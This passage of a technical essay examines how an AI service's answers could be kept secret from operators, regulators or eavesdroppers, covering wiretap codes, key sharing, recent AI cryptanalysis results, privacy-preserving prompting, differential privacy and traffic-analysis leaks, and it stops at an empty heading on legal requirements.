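An operator does not read everything it could. At the service with a hundred million answers a day, a thousand employees who each read 500 of them would get through half a million, or 0.5% of the total. For nearly all the rest, a regulator who opened the file might be the only person besides the user ever to read the answer, which looks a lot like arrangement 3.

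Equivocation, however, assumes a reader with unlimited time, so for a plain-text log it is zero from the moment the log exists, even if nobody reads it. An unread log is also a risk in practice, because someone may read it later. Software can search all hundred million answers for a name, and new owners may look for things the old ones never did.

Law can protect users' answers more strongly than the operator's indifference does, since a statute or contract might forbid the operator to open them, under heavy penalty. Such a rule can resemble noise on the operator's channel. If staff left 99.9% of the answers unopened, the operator would appear to have a channel that erases 99.9% of them, and Wyner's formula would then give the regulator a secrecy capacity of 0.999 bits per digit.

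The calculation fails because Wyner's noise is random, whereas an employee who breaks the rule chooses which file to open. Suppose the former employer in the settlement dispute has a friend at the AI company. That friend will look for one particular answer, and it won't help the user that the other hundred million remain unopened. Ozarow and Wyner's second model lets the excluded reader choose what to see, but it requires a coded message and a firm limit on how much the reader sees. The operator's log is in plain text, and the limit holds only if the staff obey the rule.

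METR's account of how it protects confidential information (2026) draws a similar distinction. It describes access limits, under which only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can generate and see its output, and norms of behaviour meant to reduce the risk of slips. Norms differ from access limits in that they govern what people do with information they can already see. A law against reading one's own logs is therefore a norm, even though a court can enforce it.

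Such a law may well protect users better than a wiretap code. It applies to ordinary text, and a company with a lot to lose may follow it carefully. But its protection depends on whether the operator chooses to comply, while Wyner's guarantee holds whatever the eavesdropper does with the signal.

Of the rules an operator could follow, deletion comes closest to providing secrecy. If the regulator takes a copy of an answer and the operator then destroys all of its own copies, the regulator has something the operator lacks. Anyone who later searches, steals or subpoenas the operator's files will not find the answer there. Deletion doesn't provide secrecy before it happens, since the operator could already have read the answer. The regulator must also take the operator's word that it deleted everything, because the regulator can't tell from its own copy whether another survives.

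## Secrecy when the monitor sees as much as the reader

When a monitor has an exact copy of every output, a code without a key cannot hide anything from it that the authorised reader can recover. The reader needs some other advantage, and the oldest is a secret key. Information theory gives the exact rate at which a key makes up for a poor channel.

### A key shared with one reader

Schaefer, Khisti and Poor (2017), in *Secure Broadcasting Using Independent Secret Keys*, begin with Wyner's model and give the sender and the reader R_K bits of shared key per transmitted digit. If the eavesdropper's channel is a degraded version of the reader's, the secrecy capacity is

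C_s = max min{I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) + R_K, I(X;Y)}.

The first term is the reader's lead over the eavesdropper plus the key. The second is what the reader's channel can carry at all, which no key can raise. In the earlier example, the reader gets 5% of the digits wrong and the eavesdropper 20%, so a block of 1,000 digits works out like this:

| Key bits | Secret message bits | Random bits the sender must still add |
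|---|---|---|
| 0 | 436 | 278 |
| 100 | 536 | 178 |
| 278 | 714 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 714 | 0 |

Without a key, the sender fills the eavesdropper's channel with 278 random bits, which use up that much of the reader's capacity. Key bits can replace them because they are just as random to the eavesdropper. The reader already knows the key bits, so the freed capacity can carry the message instead. Once the key reaches 278 bits, it fills the eavesdropper's channel, and a longer key frees no more capacity.

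The sender can reach the same rate by encrypting 278 of the message bits with a one-time pad. The encrypted bits look random to the eavesdropper, so they can replace the coin tosses that protect the other 436.

Now give the eavesdropper an exact copy of what the reader receives. With Z = Y the lead disappears, leaving

C_s = max min{R_K, I(X;Y)}.

The same formula holds if the eavesdropper's signal is better than the reader's. For a text file, where nobody's copy has errors, it describes the one-time pad, in which each key bit hides one message bit, up to the capacity of the line. The formula no longer depends on how much the monitor sees, so a sender with enough key doesn't need to know that.

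### Two readers with separate keys

In arrangement 2, the operator and the regulator both read the outputs. If they hold the same key, both can read the same encrypted copy. But the sender may have agreed on a separate key with each of them, in which case a pad made from one reader's key makes the text unreadable to the other.

Suppose the message is 1011, the operator's key is 0110 and the regulator's key is 1100. The sender transmits 1101 for the operator and 0111 for the regulator, which is eight bits for a four-bit message. An outsider who combines the two transmissions gets 1010, which shows where the two keys differ but reveals nothing about the message.

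Schaefer and colleagues prove that nobody can do better on a noiseless line. With independent keys, the secrecy capacity is ½ max H(X), half of what a shared key would allow. A short argument shows why. Write K₁ and K₂ for the two keys and X for everything the sender transmits. Then

H(X) ≥ H(X|K₂) = I(X;K₁|K₂) + H(X|K₁,K₂) ≥ H(M) + H(M).

Before X arrives, someone who holds both keys knows nothing about the message, so H(X|K₁,K₂) is at least H(M). The other term, I(X;K₁|K₂), measures how much the regulator learns about the operator's key from X. X alone leaves M completely uncertain, but X and K₁ together determine M. Anyone who has X and then learns M, as the regulator does, therefore gains H(M) bits about K₁.

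With separate pads, the service that produces 100 gigabytes of answers a day would transmit 200 gigabytes and use up 200 gigabytes of key.

Noise changes the best method. If the outsider has the clearest signal, with the operator's channel a degraded version of the outsider's and the regulator's a degraded version of the operator's, two separately encrypted messages are still optimal. The sender can put them in layers, as in the earlier scheme with a basic string and changes to it. If the outsider has the worst signal, the keys do more good as random filling, and Schaefer and colleagues find

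C_s = max min{I(X;Y₁), I(X;Y₂), ½[I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂) − I(X;Z)]}.

With the earlier error rates of 1% for the operator, 10% for the regulator and 20% for the outsider, the three terms are 0.919, 0.531 and 0.586. The sender can therefore hide 0.531 bits per digit, compared with 0.253 without keys. This is the regulator's full capacity, so using separate keys does not lower the rate.

The regulator's key can supply all the random bits needed to hide the message from the outsider. In a block of 1,000 digits, the sender uses 278 bits of the key to fill the outsider's channel. The regulator already knows those bits, so its channel has room for 531 message bits. The operator has no key and must decode both the key bits and the message, 809 bits in all, which fits within the 919 its channel can carry.

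Separate keys start to lower the limit as the outsider's view improves. If the outsider's error rate falls to 10%, the third term falls to 0.460 and sets the limit. If all three parties receive exact copies, the third term is ½, as in the noiseless result. When the outsider's channel lies between the other two, the best scheme combines encryption with random filling.

### Making a key in public

One-time pads and other shared-key schemes require a key that both parties already have. In *Secret Key Agreement by Public Discussion from Common Information* (1993), Ueli Maurer showed that two parties can sometimes create a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they say to each other. They need correlated observations that differ from the eavesdropper's, and a public channel that the eavesdropper can hear but not alter.

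His example is a satellite that broadcasts random digits so faintly that everyone gets some wrong. Suppose the sender and the reader each get 20% wrong, while the eavesdropper has a better dish and gets only 10% wrong. The reader's digits then differ from the sender's 32% of the time, and the eavesdropper's differ from the sender's only 26% of the time. The eavesdropper starts ahead, but the other two can reverse this:

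1. The sender picks a random bit and combines it with each of the next five satellite digits, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.
2. The sender announces the five results publicly.
3. The reader combines them with the reader's own five satellite digits, which gives five guesses at the secret bit. The reader keeps the block only if all five guesses agree, and announces which blocks to keep.
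4. The eavesdropper also gets five guesses for each block, and can do no better than a majority vote.

| Digits per block | Blocks kept | Reader's error rate | Eavesdropper's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 35% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 15% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 7 | 7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The reader discards the doubtful blocks. The eavesdropper would prefer to discard different ones but cannot change the reader's choice. The two legitimate parties then correct the reader's remaining errors in public and use privacy amplification to remove what the eavesdropper knows. With these error rates, blocks of five or seven digits produce only about two secret bits from every 10,000 satellite digits.

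The method works even if the eavesdropper's dish is better still, provided that the blocks are long enough, the eavesdropper gets some digits wrong, and the sender and reader do better than chance. It fails if the eavesdropper receives the satellite's digits perfectly. The eavesdropper is then missing only the sender's and reader's errors, which are independent of each other, so I(X;Y|Z), the upper limit on any key made in public, is zero.

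Feedback from the reader can do something similar on the wiretap channel itself. Swap the familiar error rates, so that the reader gets 20% of the digits wrong and the eavesdropper 5%. Without feedback the secrecy capacity is zero. *Secret Sharing over Fast-Fading MIMO Wiretap Channels* (2008) outlines a way round this in which the reader becomes the sender of the key. The original sender first transmits random digits. The reader combines each received digit with one digit of a coded key and announces the result on a public line. The original sender knows what went out, removes it and recovers each digit of the coded key with a 20% chance of error. The eavesdropper tries the same thing but has two sources of error, the reader's and the eavesdropper's own, and is wrong with probability

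0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23.

On this reversed channel the eavesdropper has the worse view. The key rate is

I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z) = h(0.23) − h(0.20) = 0.778 − 0.722 = 0.056 bits per digit.

Because the two parties' errors are independent, this equals the upper limit I(X;Y|Z), so no amount of further discussion can improve on it.

The calculation holds only if the eavesdropper does not share the reader's errors. A monitor with the same text file as the reader can remove all of the reader's noise and read the coded key, so feedback does not help in this case.

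The missing noise could come from outside the channel. *The Wiretap Channel with Generalized Feedback* (2015) considers a sender and reader who also have correlated observations from an outside source. If the eavesdropper's channel is less noisy than the reader's, the secret key has to come entirely from those observations. Two devices that measure the same radio link might make a key from their measurements and use it to encrypt an AI system's answers. The noise would protect the key, and the encrypted text could be sent as an ordinary file.

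With a private feedback line, the reader can generate a key and send it back, which makes all this unnecessary. But this requires a line that the monitor can't read, which the two parties lacked in the first place.

### One encrypted copy for two readers

Ordinary encryption avoids both the long key and the halved rate. The sender picks a random 256-bit session key and encrypts the answers once with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The sender then encrypts one copy of the session key with the operator's public key and another with the regulator's. Each reader recovers the session key with its own private key and uses it to decrypt the same file. Email encryption programs have long handled messages with several recipients this way.

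With ML-KEM, a US key-establishment standard meant to resist quantum computers, each wrapped copy of the session key takes a little over a kilobyte. Two copies would triple the size of a one-kilobyte answer, but they would add a negligible amount to the day's 100 gigabytes if one session key covers all of it. A second pad would add another 100 gigabytes.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about separate keys, which concerns eavesdroppers with unlimited computing power. Such an eavesdropper could try all 2²⁵⁶ session keys and recognise the one that produces readable text. Real eavesdroppers can't, unless someone finds a shortcut, and benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that nobody has proved there isn't one.

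That gap mattered less when human experts needed decades to find shortcuts. By autumn 2026, AI systems were finding new mathematics quickly, and people had begun to ask whether these systems would break ciphers next.

### What AI has done to ciphers

AES, the cipher that would protect the answers themselves, has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a shortened version with seven rounds of scrambling, while the full version has ten. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) saw no threat to AES and thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger.

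Anthropic's other result in July significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard, though HAWK is a scheme for signing messages rather than hiding them. Its middle version was designed for 128 bits of security, meaning an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ operations to break it. Aumasson puts its security after the attack at 108 bits at most. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours on a design that had survived two years of expert review, and that HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme.

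The result that caused the most alarm came on 30 November and concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM. That standard relies on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in about n^(log n) time, where n measures the size of each structured component. Cryptographers had believed the time grew much faster with n.

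CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers who saw the work in advance, explains why ML-KEM withstands the new attack. The speed-up appears as n grows, but ML-KEM keeps n fixed at 256 and reaches higher security levels by using more components. At that size, the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest version, vastly more than existing attacks that are already infeasible. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG also considered it good news that unstructured lattices, though less efficient, resisted the new method.

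CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach the standards. It recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) advises ML-KEM users to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is more likely than the attack to expose their data.

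A broader theoretical result has even less practical effect. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, including every input a computer could store.

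Rumours also spread in November that AI had broken RSA, the older public-key method still in wide use. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* calls them unfounded. AI did help to crack smaller RSA numbers, including RSA-896, but by brute-force computation rather than by exploiting a new weakness. The version in common use, RSA-2048, has more than twice as many digits.

Warnings have gone further than the published results. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that public-key encryption depends on shaky assumptions that AI might overturn. On 2 December, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and that the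 NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The NSA didn't name the companies or the algorithms, or say whether the discoveries went beyond the published ones (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

No practical attack on AES, ML-KEM or RSA-2048 is publicly known, but an unpublished one can't be ruled out. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, mentions speculation that AI labs are withholding results too dangerous to publish, but is inclined to doubt it. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also sees no immediate threat, but wants systems that can switch algorithms easily and more use of cryptography based on hash functions, which have fewer patterns for an AI to exploit. He has a commercial interest in hash-based cryptography, since he helped invent a proof system that uses it and runs a company built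 on that system, but CIRG also recommends a wider choice of methods.

Confidential AI outputs are most at risk when they must stay secret for a long time. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. In ten years, advice about a settlement offer may be worthless to an eavesdropper, but an answer about a hereditary disease could still harm the user or the user's children.

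### Secrecy that would survive a break

A one-time pad would remain secure after any of these advances, because the enciphered text gives an eavesdropper no reason to prefer one message of the right length to another. Even a proof that P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can in theory be solved quickly, wouldn't help the eavesdropper. Wyner's codes are also secure against any algorithm, because they limit how much information reaches the eavesdropper in the first place.

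But neither Wyner's codes nor one-time pads can simply replace ordinary encryption if it fails. Wyner's codes rely on noise in what the monitor receives, and a monitor with a copy of the text receives it without noise. A pad has to reach both ends by a route that doesn't depend on the cipher that might fail. If the operator sends the regulator a pad over an ordinary encrypted connection, someone who records the traffic and later breaks the cipher can recover the pad and every answer it protected.

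An operator and a regulator could meet in person and exchange a 32-byte AES key by hand. They would still depend on AES, but no longer on public-key mathematics, where AI has made the most progress. One-time pads also become practical if the regulator inspects only a sample. One in a thousand of the service's hundred million daily answers comes to 100 megabytes a day, so a one-terabyte disk of random digits would last about 27 years, if both parties could keep it safe that long.

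The service's users can't do the same. Each would need to collect a pad in person from a company they deal with only over the internet, and replace it when it ran out. A pad shared between the operator and the regulator doesn't protect the user's own connection, which has already carried the same answer under ordinary encryption.

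## What secrecy from noise costs in usefulness

A sender and a reader who can't share a key may still be able to hide a message with noise, but the noise can make the message less useful. The loss depends on where the noise goes. Random digits in a wiretap code take up transmission capacity without damaging the message. Errors in a shared answer make it worse for everyone who reads it. Noise in a log can blur one sensitive fact about each user, along with anything correlated with that fact.

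### Capacity spent on random digits

In Wyner's example with an error-free main channel and a tap that flips one digit in ten, a block of 1,000 digits carries 469 message bits and 531 random ones, so secrecy takes up 53% of the capacity. The reader still gets the whole message without errors, but sending it takes more digits. The service that produces 100 gigabytes of answers a day would have to transmit about 213 gigabytes, 113 of them random.

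The sender can avoid this loss of rate for text that needs no protection. Suppose half of each block carries sensitive text in the secrecy code and the other half carries ordinary text uncoded. The block then holds about 235 secret bits and 500 ordinary ones, 735 in total. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman proved that switching between codes like this loses nothing, because the product of rate and equivocation stays at Wyner's maximum of 0.469.

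On a channel with Gaussian noise, the share of capacity lost to secrecy grows with transmit power. In the table, the eavesdropper's noise is always five times the reader's.

| Signal-to-noise ratios (reader, eavesdropper) | Reader's capacity, bits per use | Secrecy capacity, bits per use | Secret share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 79% |
| 1.5, 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 71% |
| 15, 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
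| 150, 30 | 3.62 | 1.14 | 32% |
| 1,500, 300 | 5.28 | 1.16 | 22% |

Once the reader and the eavesdropper both receive strong signals, ten times the power adds about 1.66 bits per channel use to the reader's capacity and almost as much to the eavesdropper's, so the sender has to fill nearly all the new capacity with random material. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman therefore thought their results were most useful where power is scarce.

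Other messages can again replace the random material, with each message hidden by the others. With signal-to-noise ratios of 150 for the reader and 30 for the eavesdropper, four independent messages of about 0.9 bits per use fill the reader's channel, so an operator could send a regulator four users' answers in each block. But if one of those users is the eavesdropper, they already know one answer and might use it to work out the others.

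### Noise in an answer that everyone reads

Suppose an AI system advises "accept" or "reject" equally often, and its software reverses the verdict 11% of the time before anyone sees it. The binary entropy h(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so each reader gets about half a bit of information about the original verdict instead of one bit. The user and an outsider with a copy lose the same amount, so the noise gives the user no advantage. The user gets the reversed verdict about one time in nine, and the outsider can still guess the original with 89% accuracy.

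Repetition weakens even this protection. If the software makes a new random choice for each reply, someone who sees five replies to the same question can take a majority vote and be wrong only 1.1% of the time.

Random delays have the same weakness. Many AI services save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so an unusually quick reply can reveal what another customer recently asked. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines a proposed defence that adds random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. In the simulation supporting this defence, a reply took 5 milliseconds with reused work and 50 without. An attacker who could average nine replies would reduce the noise to about 7 milliseconds, far less than the 45-millisecond gap. The paper proves that independent delays must grow with the number of replies the attacker can time.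 Every customer has to wait through these delays.

### Noise that the reader can remove

Now suppose the service and the user's software share a secret list of random choices that determines which verdicts the service reverses. The software undoes the reversals, so the user gets the full bit while an outsider still gets half. The list is a secret key, and each entry has half a bit of entropy and hides half a bit of the verdict. If the service reverses half of all verdicts instead of 11%, the list is a one-time pad and the outsider learns nothing. In both cases, the noise doesn't reduce the user's accuracy.

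Some recent systems use this principle to hide a user's prompt from the operator. Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SharedRequest*, give the example of a request for career suggestions for someone in cybersecurity, where only the occupation is sensitive. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The user's software encrypts the occupation and a random seed so that only the operator can read them.
2. An intermediary groups requests with the same general wording and sends the operator a shuffled batch of real and invented occupations.
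3. The operator answers them all, uses the seed to generate a pseudo-random mask and adds it to the user's answer, which the intermediary then can't read.
4. The user's software generates the same mask and subtracts it.

The operator sees the real occupation but doesn't know which user it belongs to, or whether it is real. In its basic form, the scheme assumes that the intermediary and the operator don't collude. It scored more than 20% higher on usefulness than earlier methods that alter the prompt. The invented requests require extra computation, although grouping reduces it by a factor of up to 5.6.

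In *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the user's own device writes the decoys. It sends the real query among, say, nine false ones and records the real one's position, which amounts to a key of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The device also adds noise to all ten queries. On 500 real questions to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, accuracy was 72.6%, the same as without protection.

The secrecy was incomplete, however. When Liu and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to pick out the real query, it succeeded 22.7% of the time with nine decoys and 10.3% with 29, two to three times the rate expected by chance. It also recovered about half the tokens of the full query, regardless of the number of decoys.

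If a user told the regulator which of the ten queries was real, the regulator would know something the operator didn't, as arrangement 3 requires. But the operator would have all ten answers in plain text, so its uncertainty about which was real would be at most 3.3 bits.

### Noise aimed at one sensitive fact

A regulator might want to know what advice an AI system gives without learning which users are in financial trouble. Here the authorised reader and the excluded reader are the same party. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) notes that this differs from the wiretap channel, which has a separate eavesdropper. With only one recipient, the operator can't exploit a difference between channels and has to decide what to release.

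Let S be the sensitive fact, U the useful data and Y the version of U that the operator releases. The privacy-utility trade-off is then

minimise I(S;Y) subject to I(U;Y) ≥ R,

where R is the amount of useful information that the recipient must get. If S and U are the same thing, every useful bit is also a leaked bit, and the leakage can't be less than R. If S and U are independent, the operator can release U unchanged and leak nothing.

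Most cases lie in between. At most H(U|S) bits of U are unrelated to S, so the leakage is at least R − H(U|S). The operator can limit the leakage to R × I(S;U)/H(U) by releasing a random selection of records unchanged and withholding the rest. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) shows by example that the minimum leakage can equal either limit.

Secrecy is easy when the useful fact and the sensitive fact are independent. If a record contains two independent yes-or-no fields, the kind of advice and a diagnosis, deleting the diagnosis keeps one useful bit and leaks nothing about the diagnosis. Secrecy is harder when the useful fact reveals the sensitive one. For example, the advice might be "accept" or "reject", and in 90% of cases it might match whether the user urgently needs money.

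| What the operator releases | Useful information, bits per record | Leakage about need for money, bits per record |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict unchanged | 1 | 0.531 |
| Every verdict, with 11% reversed | 0.5 | 0.303 |
| A random half of the verdicts, unchanged | 0.5 | 0.266 |

On average, withholding half the verdicts leaks less than reversing some of them for the same amount of useful information. But withholding gives no protection to users whose verdicts are released, while reversals leave some doubt about every user's verdict.

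Makhdoumi and colleagues propose a practical method that starts with the full data and repeatedly merges the two values whose combination reduces leakage the most, as long as at least R bits of useful information remain. For example, it might combine "reject the offer" and "ask for more" into "do not accept". The method picks the best merger available at each step, but the final result may not be the best overall.

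Mutual information is also a questionable measure of usefulness. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) points out that any one-to-one scrambling of the data gets the highest possible score, even if the result has no practical use. *Information-Theoretic Privacy with General Distortion Constraints* (Kalantari, Kosut and Sankar, 2017) instead limits distortion, which is how far the released data differ from the original.

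The wording of such a limit matters. Suppose a regulator requires a large log to be accurate to within some tolerance with 99% probability. By Kalantari and colleagues' formula, the method that leaks least meets the tolerance 99% of the time and releases a useless log the other 1%. That reduces the average leakage by only 1%, but the regulator might receive the useless log when it most needs an accurate one.

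### Differential privacy

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people, so many designers prefer a guarantee that covers each person. Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for every such pair and every set A of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ allows a small probability that the limit fails. Smaller values give more privacy. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) describes a related condition that limits the mutual information between one person's record and the output. This condition resembles semantic security in that it must hold for every distribution of the data, even against an observer who knows all the other records.

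Differential privacy can have very little effect on accuracy when the regulator wants a total. Suppose 10,000 of a million conversations contain a certain piece of bad advice. One conversation can change that count by at most 1. The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, and with ε = 1 and δ = 0 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the regulator would learn the count almost exactly. However, the operator would do the counting, and the regulator couldn't check it without seeing the conversations.

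Under local differential privacy, each user's device adds the noise before the data leaves it, so nobody else needs to hold the true records. The inequality must then hold for any two inputs a user might have. Random reversals achieve this for a yes-or-no fact:

| ε | Share of answers reversed | Information left, bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.16 |
| 2.09 | 11% | 0.50 |
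| 3 | 4.7% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.999 |

If each of the million devices reports whether a conversation contained the bad advice, with ε = 1, the regulator can still correct for the reversals and estimate the total, but the standard error is about 1,000 instead of 1.4. Individual reports are almost worthless as evidence, since fewer than 3% of the conversations marked "yes" would contain the advice.

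Noise damages whole texts more than totals, because changing one word can alter the meaning of a sentence. Liu and colleagues measured the damage to prompts at ε = 3. Besides the 500 questions with checkable answers, they sent Qwen3-32B 500 open-ended requests and scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| Treatment of the prompt | Correct answers | Score on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 4.72 |
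| CUSTEXT+ | 43.8% | 3.79 |
| SANTEXT+ | 39.6% | 3.56 |
| InferDPT | 36.6% | 3.21 |
| TextObfuscator | 27.6% | 2.93 |
| DP-Forward | 21.4% | 2.71 |

Even the best of the five noise methods lost 29 percentage points. The ranking among them is less certain, because the methods don't all define privacy the same way and Liu and colleagues adapted those that didn't fit their set-up. The researchers were also comparing these methods with their own.

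Noise during training has a cost too. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, trained five models to write artificial versions of private records while protecting the people in the originals. One collection consisted of verbal autopsies, which are interviews about how someone died. Another consisted of book summaries. The results for Qwen-2.5-14B were:

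| Measure | No privacy | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of autopsy texts, tokens | 203 | 105 |
| Grammar score of autopsy texts, out of 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on them to identify cause of death | 87% | 85% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on the book summaries to identify one of 227 genres | 31% | 9% |

A researcher interested only in the cause of death would lose little, but the finer distinctions between genres mostly disappeared. Çano and Habernal say that strong privacy shortened the texts by at least 77%, but by their token counts the smallest reduction was about 43%, from 145 tokens to 82.

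Some methods preserve quality by accepting a very large ε. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) reports tests of DP-BART, which rewrites text, on Reddit posts about mental health. Coherence fell from a baseline of 0.393 to 0.324 at ε = 1,500 and 0.184 at ε = 250. Even at ε = 250, one person's text can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸. This guarantee rules out practically nothing, so only testing can show any real protection.

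Aiming the noise more precisely does less damage. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which software first marks the sensitive words in a document. The model then calculates the probabilities for its next token with and without those words, and the software blends the two so that the result stays close to the version without them. The paper reports a sixfold improvement over related methods in perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model scores as more natural. The model must run once more per token for each group of sensitive words, and the guarantee covers only words that the software marked. In principle, this approach could also limit the leaks of hidden context described earlier.

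### Hiding the size and timing of packets

An encrypted packet's length is that of its contents plus a constant, which helped make possible the attack that Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft describe in *Whisper Leak*. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then tested how well their classifiers could identify versions of the question held back from training.

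The score, which had a maximum of 100%, combined the share of target conversations the classifier caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest result was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing.

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that an observer could catch a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. This projection is fragile. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to catch half the targets instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce that drop. A test of that size can't show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. In its own statement on *Whisper Leak*,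 Microsoft acknowledges that the amount and variety of the data limit these estimates.

The paper tested three defences, each on a version of GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Classifier's score before and after | Main cost | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each packet | 97.5% → 92.9% | Some extra data | Number and timing of packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts, after short waits | Combined size and timing of each group |
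| Injecting false packets at random times | 98.1% → 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic | Patterns that survive among the false packets |

The defences worked unusually poorly for this model. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which already sent 4.4 tokens at a time, still scored 99%.

Padding is another kind of noise that the user can remove. It is encrypted along with the answer, so the user's software can identify and discard it, while an observer without the key can't. Software can't undo a delay, because the user has already waited. Injected packets are therefore attractive despite the extra traffic, because they let the real tokens arrive as soon as they are ready.

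OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or had collected their main data. Other providers declined or didn't reply. Microsoft considers its own service no longer at practical risk. A score of 92.9% doesn't rule this out, because it comes from a test in which the target topic was common. Microsoft's judgement is plausible for a single conversation about a rare topic, but less reassuring for someone who returns to the same topic every week, because an observer can combine evidence from those conversations.

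Encrypted traffic still leaks information when it has no added protection. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models on their own server. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six types of request was made with 76.7% accuracy. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The test used only ten prompts for each type of request, so it covered little of the variety in real conversations.

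Stronger protection requires sending packets of one size at a fixed rate. To hide an answer's length as well, the service would have to pad every answer to the length of the longest. If the average answer is one kilobyte and the longest is nine, the day's traffic rises from 100 gigabytes to 900. Each user also has to wait as long as the longest answer takes to send.

### Who bears the cost

| Method | User | Operator | Regulator |
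|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap code | Larger downloads | Random digits and extra bandwidth | Larger downloads, if it is an authorised reader |
| Noise in the answer itself | Wrong or poorer answers | A less useful product | Sees the altered answer, as the user does |
| Noise that the user can remove | A key to protect or decoys to write | Computation for any decoys | Can't remove the noise unless it has the key too |
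| Noise only in the regulator's copy | None | Little | Keeps totals but loses individual cases |
| Padding, batching and injected packets | More data and sometimes a short wait | Up to about three times the traffic | None, if it gets the decrypted text |

An operator that can choose among these methods has a reason to prefer adding noise to the regulator's copy. The noise costs the operator little and leaves customers' answers intact, and the operator can present it as protecting users' privacy. It also makes any particular failure hard to prove. If 1% of answers are harmful and the operator's software reverses 11% of the "harmful" and "harmless" labels, only about one in thirteen answers labelled "harmful" is actually harmful.

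That may be acceptable to a regulator that only needs to know how common a problem is. But a regulator investigating a complaint needs the original answer, so the operator would have to keep an unaltered copy and produce it on request.

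## Confidential AI services and what a regulator can inspect

Not every inspection needs the original answers. An inspector can examine a service's outputs to three different degrees:

1. Reading the content. The inspector sees the prompts and answers.
2. Checking a stated property. The inspector learns whether a claim about the content is true, such as "none of these answers explains how to make a nerve agent", but doesn't see the content.
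3. Seeing aggregates. The inspector gets only totals, such as how many answers last month mentioned suicide.

A one-kilobyte answer can hold about 8,000 bits. A yes-or-no check reveals at most one bit, and a slightly noisy total over a million conversations reveals almost nothing about any single conversation. But someone who can ask 20 yes-or-no questions of their own choosing about an answer can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a checking system has to fix the permitted questions in advance.

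### What the law requires

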